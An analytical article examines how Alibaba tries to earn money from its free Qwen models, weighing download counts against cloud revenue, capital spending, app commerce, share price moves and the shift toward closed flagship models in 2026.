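Alibaba earns nothing when someone downloads a Qwen model from Hugging Face. The company expects the free models to bring in customers who rent its computing power, pay for models it runs on its own servers, or shop through its Qwen app. Growth in its cloud business sped up through 2026, but its financial results don't link that growth to downloads. By late November its shares had fallen about 43 per cent since the start of the year, while Qwen's monthly downloads had roughly tripled.

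### How Alibaba expects to earn money from free models

Most of the money is supposed to come from Alibaba Cloud. A developer who tries a small Qwen model on a laptop may later need to rent hardware to run a larger one or serve thousands of users. Fortune describes a cycle in which more developers adopt the models and make derivatives, which attract more users. Alibaba adds to this by selling Qwen through its cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa. Hugging Face sees Qwen as part of an infrastructure strategy in which Alibaba develops its models, chips, cloud platform and applications together.

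According to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*, Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60 per cent of them served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud. A company that runs Qwen on these chips pays Alibaba for the hardware even though the model weights are free.

Alibaba also sells access to models that it runs itself, a business it calls model-as-a-service. The chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in March 2026 that stronger models in this service make the company's other cloud products more attractive. Management had made a similar point on a call in November 2025, when it said that customers who use more AI also need more computing power, storage and traditional cloud services, according to VectorShift's *2026 q2 summary*. By this reasoning, a model that loses money can still be worth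 having. The same reasoning applies to closed models, but open weights also let developers try a model and build on it before dealing with the company.

The Qwen app earns money in a different way. On 15 January 2026 Alibaba connected it to its shopping sites, its travel and map services, and the payment service Alipay, so that users could order food or book a trip from the chat. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) put the number of people who had shopped this way by the end of February at about 140 million. Six months later the company gave a figure of 250 million. Alibaba already charges merchants for advertising and takes commissions on its shopping sites, so extra orders can bring in revenue without a subscription fee.

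People who use the app don't need Hugging Face. Open weights may help the app indirectly, since it ran on Qwen3.5 and outside developers test and improve models of that generation. Alibaba hasn't put a value on that help.

### From a download to a sale

For a download to earn Alibaba money through the cloud, several things have to happen in turn. The public evidence is good for the first two steps and poor after that:

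| Step | Public evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A developer downloads Qwen | Hugging Face's counters | How many people the requests represent |
| The developer builds something with it | Derivatives on the Hub; deployments on Runpod | How many projects reach paying customers |
| The project moves to Alibaba Cloud | None | Alibaba's share of the servers that run Qwen |
| The developer pays for a hosted Qwen model | More than a million users of Model Studio in September 2025 | Revenue, and how many users started with open weights |
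| The customer buys other cloud services | Statements by management | How much Qwen users spend on them |
| Alibaba makes a profit | Profit of the whole cloud business | The cost of developing and publishing the open models |

The move to Alibaba Cloud is the least certain step because the Apache 2.0 licence lets any cloud company run Qwen for its customers and keep the revenue. Qwen is the most deployed self-hosted language model on Runpod, for example, but customers there pay Runpod for the processors and Alibaba gets nothing.

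Geography further weakens the link. Hugging Face isn't accessible in China, so most of the downloads it counts presumably come from elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud's strongest market is China, where the research firm Omdia put its share of the AI cloud market at 38.1 per cent in 2025. The company operates data centres in 29 regions worldwide and can serve customers abroad, but a developer in Europe or the United States who needs more computing power than a laptop has is likely to have an account with another cloud provider already. Downloads from ModelScope would probably be a better guide for investors to future customers in China than the Hugging Face total.

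Alibaba could settle much of this by publishing its cloud revenue from outside China, or the share of new cloud customers who had already used an open Qwen model. The closest figure it publishes is for "AI-related products", which also include computing power for customers who may run other companies' models. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba attributed its recent growth to AI laboratories that train and run models, and to internet, car, robotics, finance and biotechnology companies.

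### Cloud revenue and capital spending

The figures below are in billions of yuan (about seven to the US dollar at the end of 2025). Cloud profit is adjusted EBITA, Alibaba's own measure of operating profit, which excludes interest, taxes, amortization and some other items. Capital spending covers the whole group, but data centres and chips account for the recent increases.

| Quarter ending | Cloud revenue | Growth over a year | Cloud profit | Capital spending |
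|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 39.8 | 34% | About 4.0 | 31.5 |
| 31 December 2025 | 43.3 | 36% | 3.9 | 29.0 |
| 30 June 2026 | 48.4 | 45% | 5.6 | 67.7 |
| 30 September 2026 | 61.0 | 53% | 8.8 | 50.5 |

The revenue for September 2025 comes from EHangzhou's *Demand for AI services drives Q3 growth for Alibaba* (2025), and the profit is calculated from the growth Alibaba reported a year later. The cloud figures have included T-Head since June 2026, but this barely affects the comparison. For the March quarter, which includes the January announcement, Alibaba reported that cloud revenue from outside customers grew by 40 per cent and that AI products made up 30 per cent of it.

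Revenue from AI-related products reached 17.9 billion yuan in the latest quarter. It had at least doubled from a year earlier in each of the previous 13 quarters, starting in the quarter that included August 2023, when Alibaba published its first open models. This growth fits the company's account of its strategy but is weak support for it, because demand for AI grew everywhere in the months after ChatGPT came out, and a new product line can easily double from a small base.

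Downloads also grew much faster than revenue. Qwen had 87.5 million downloads in December 2025 in Lambert and Brand's series, and The Stochastic Parrot's percentages imply about 280 million in September 2026. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose by 41 per cent between the quarters that ended in those two months. The gap doesn't disprove a link, because customers can take a long time to go from a trial to a contract, but it does mean that a jump in downloads is little help in predicting the next quarter's sales.

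In the six months to September 2026, Alibaba's capital spending was 118 billion yuan, more than the 109 billion its cloud business took in. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) reports that the company attributed the latest increase partly to faster expansion, higher component prices and extra processors for AI agents. Free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, and Alibaba had sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI. Wu expects computing investments to pay for themselves within three years and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

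AI Labs and Applications, the Alibaba division that develops Qwen, loses money. It contains the model laboratories, the Qwen app and QwenWork, an AI agent for office work. In the September quarter it had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and a loss of 10.5 billion, more than the cloud business's entire profit. Alibaba attributed the increase in the loss from a year earlier to investment in AI and the cost of running the app. It doesn't report the cost of the open models separately, so outsiders can't calculate whether the models pay for themselves, even if some of the cloud business's sales are credited to them.

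### The billion downloads in Alibaba's results

In one sentence of its results for the December quarter, published on 19 March 2026, Alibaba wrote that Qwen had passed one billion cumulative downloads "on Hugging Face as of January 21, 2026". KrASIA had reported the same total on 22 January and credited it to Hugging Face. Alibaba's wording makes it much less likely that the figure was a mislabelled total for all platforms, as it had seemed without the filing.

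Growth still can't account for the difference between the billion and the previous week's 700 million, so the two totals must cover different things. The 700 million is close to the total for tracked language models at the end of 2025 in Lambert and Brand's series. Alibaba doesn't explain the change, but the billion may include Qwen's embedding models and other kinds that the series leaves out, or copies on other accounts.

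The larger total also fits the later numbers. Hugging Face counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, of which probably no more than 200 million came before 21 January. Adding the rest to a billion gives about 2.85 billion by the end of July and three billion by mid-August, when Alibaba announced that total. The three billion could therefore have come from Hugging Face alone, although CCPIT described it as covering all platforms. If it did, almost no downloads came from the other platforms, which is hard to believe in the case of ModelScope.

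### Alibaba's shares in January 2026

The download figures reached investors in the middle of other news about the company:

| Date in January 2026 | News | Alibaba's New York shares |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 7 | Interconnects publishes its download charts | |
| Thursday 8 | Reports that China may allow some imports of Nvidia's H200 chips | Up more than 5% |
| Friday 9 | AIBase publishes its research on Qwen | Part of the gain lost in early trading |
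| Monday 12 | Press reports of 700 million downloads | Up 4.41% to $157.61 before the market opened |
| Thursday 15 | Alibaba connects the Qwen app to its shopping and payment services | |
| Wednesday 21 | Qwen passes one billion downloads, by Alibaba's count | |

Lahiri, who reported these price moves, linked Thursday's rise to the chips. Nvidia's H200 is a powerful AI processor, and a cloud company that can buy more of them has more computing power to sell. Monday's price implies that the shares closed at about $151 on Friday. They had ended 2025 at $145.53, so their gain for the year through Friday was smaller than Thursday's jump.

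The best argument for a connection is that Monday's rise coincided with the reports about downloads, but there are several reasons to doubt it. Few people trade before the market opens, so premarket prices can change a lot by the close. The shares may also have risen because of recent hopes for the H200, or because of the new Qwen Consumer Business Group, which Lahiri's article also mentions and which Alibaba had recently formed under its vice president Wu Jia. And the comparison with eight rivals wasn't new. It was already available in Interconnects on Wednesday, and AIBase published its version on Friday, when the shares were giving up some of their gains.

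Analysts often estimate how news affected a share price by subtracting the market's move from the share's move over the same period. On the morning of 20 November 2026, Alibaba's Hong Kong shares were up 2.36 per cent after its latest results, while the Hang Seng Tech index, which tracks technology companies listed in the city, was down 3.89 per cent. This adjustment raises Alibaba's gain to about six percentage points. In New York a few hours earlier, its shares had closed 1.26 per cent lower in the first session after the same results.

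Comparing Alibaba's January share price moves with an index would help account for the H200 reports, because the chips mattered to other Chinese technology companies too. It wouldn't separate the effect of the download figure from that of the new consumer group or hopes for the app, because all three were specific to Alibaba. Even a large gain over the index on 12 January would therefore not show that investors were responding to the download figure.

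### What analysts and investors watched

Analysts were divided about Alibaba before the January announcement, mostly over the cost of its expansion. After the November 2025 results, Morningstar wrote, "We think Alibaba stock is undervalued," but it cut its profit forecasts for the financial years 2026 to 2028 by 5 to 7 per cent because of losses in quick commerce (meal and grocery delivery within about an hour) and higher spending on AI. It also noted that management had promised high growth in cloud revenue but had not promised that growth would accelerate.

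According to TMTPOST's *Alibaba Shares Dip Despite Stronger AI-Driven Cloud Sales for September Quarter*, Goldman Sachs's analysts thought the cloud results supported the rise in Alibaba's valuation that year, but that worries about e-commerce had grown. Alibaba's New York shares fell by about 2.3 per cent that day, although cloud revenue had beaten expectations.

E-commerce matters because it is still most of Alibaba's business. The cloud business brought in about 15 per cent of revenue in the December quarter of 2025. In the quarter before, the group's adjusted profit fell 78 per cent, which Alibaba blamed mainly on quick commerce and spending on user experience and technology. A change in delivery subsidies can move the group's profit by more than the cloud business earns in a quarter.

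Alibaba's shares fell sharply during the rest of 2026 even as Qwen's downloads multiplied, which counts against the idea that popularity among developers supports the share price. 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) gives a closing price of $83.31 in New York after the November results, down about 43 per cent since the end of 2025. The Hong Kong shares had fallen by about as much. Part of the decline was due to the wider market, since the Hang Seng Tech index reached its lowest level of the year the next morning. The decline also doesn't show that Qwen is worthless to investors, who might have sold even more without it.

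The November results also show why headline profits are a poor guide. Alibaba's net income tripled to 64.4 billion yuan, but gains on investments and interest came to 73.3 billion. Without such items, profit was 19.9 billion yuan, up 92 per cent from a year earlier but well below the 26.6 billion that analysts had expected.

### Open and closed models through 2026

Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3.5 in February. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had open weights, and Qwen3.5-Plus was available only as a paid service. Willison quoted the Qwen researcher Lin Junyang, who said the paid version was the same 397-billion-parameter model running on Alibaba's servers. It could take in a million tokens of text, against 256,000 for the open model as published, and it came with web search and a tool for running code. Willison asked both versions to draw a pelican on a bicycle and found the results similar in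 quality.

Software companies have long sold hosted versions of free programs. This approach suits very large models particularly well, because hardly anyone can run an 807-gigabyte model at home. A company can inspect the open version, confirm that it could switch providers if necessary, and still pay Alibaba to host the model.

Lin had left by mid-March, when Alibaba moved Qwen into the new Alibaba Token Hub group under Wu. In the June quarter, Alibaba began reporting results for the model laboratories together with those for the consumer app and QwenWork. The open models' developers now belong to a division with products to sell and a large loss to reduce, which gives them more reason to keep some models closed.

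Alibaba at first made its flagship model open-weight. According to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), the company launched Qwen3.8-Max in August and opened the weights, all 2.4 trillion parameters of them. The model that scored 53.4 on the Intelligence Index in September was therefore open-weight, although Willison later described Kimi K3.1 Pro's result as unprecedented.

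In August 2026 The Next Web also reported that Alibaba wanted to charge the heaviest users of its open models. It could hardly charge for models already released under Apache 2.0, because that licence permanently grants free use. Charging for future models would require a new licence, perhaps with a user threshold like the one in Qwen's first licence of 2023. Alibaba would also have to identify the heaviest users, which it can't do from download counts.

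Alibaba then launched Qwen4-Max but kept its weights private. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* dates the launch to November 2026, while 饶 says Alibaba presented the model in September. 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, gives its main size as 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, so size was not the reason Alibaba withheld the weights. On 4 December, Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B with open weights.

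Two flagships are too few to establish a policy, but closing the largest models would barely affect Qwen's download ranking. On Lambert and Brand's May 2026 list, Qwen models with more than 100 billion parameters had 19 million downloads, about 1.5 per cent of the total for all listed Qwen models. Alibaba could sell its best models, give away the small ones and still have the most downloaded family, so Qwen's download lead is weak evidence of how open the company's best work is.

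### Possible curbs from Beijing, and the American chip rules

The Chinese government might restrict which models Alibaba can release openly. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Beijing had been considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models. The publication considered this a bigger threat to Qwen than American competitors. Alibaba was still able to publish Qwen4-35B-A3B in December for anyone to download, but that model is far from the company's best, so its release doesn't show that Beijing had dropped the idea.

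A ban on new releases would also take a long time to show in the download counts. More than half of the Qwen downloads on the May list were of Qwen2.5 models from 2024. Copies of those weights are on servers all over the world, and the Chinese government can't recall them. Limits on paid access would hurt Alibaba sooner, because it could no longer sell its strongest models to cloud customers abroad.

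New US controls on chip exports, announced on 16 November 2026, had a more immediate effect. Three days later Wu told investors that Alibaba would probably target cloud revenue growth of 30 to 45 per cent in the coming year, compared with the 53 per cent it had just reported. He said the company might also reduce its long-term plans for computing capacity, but he kept its goal of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, with a profit margin of 20 per cent.
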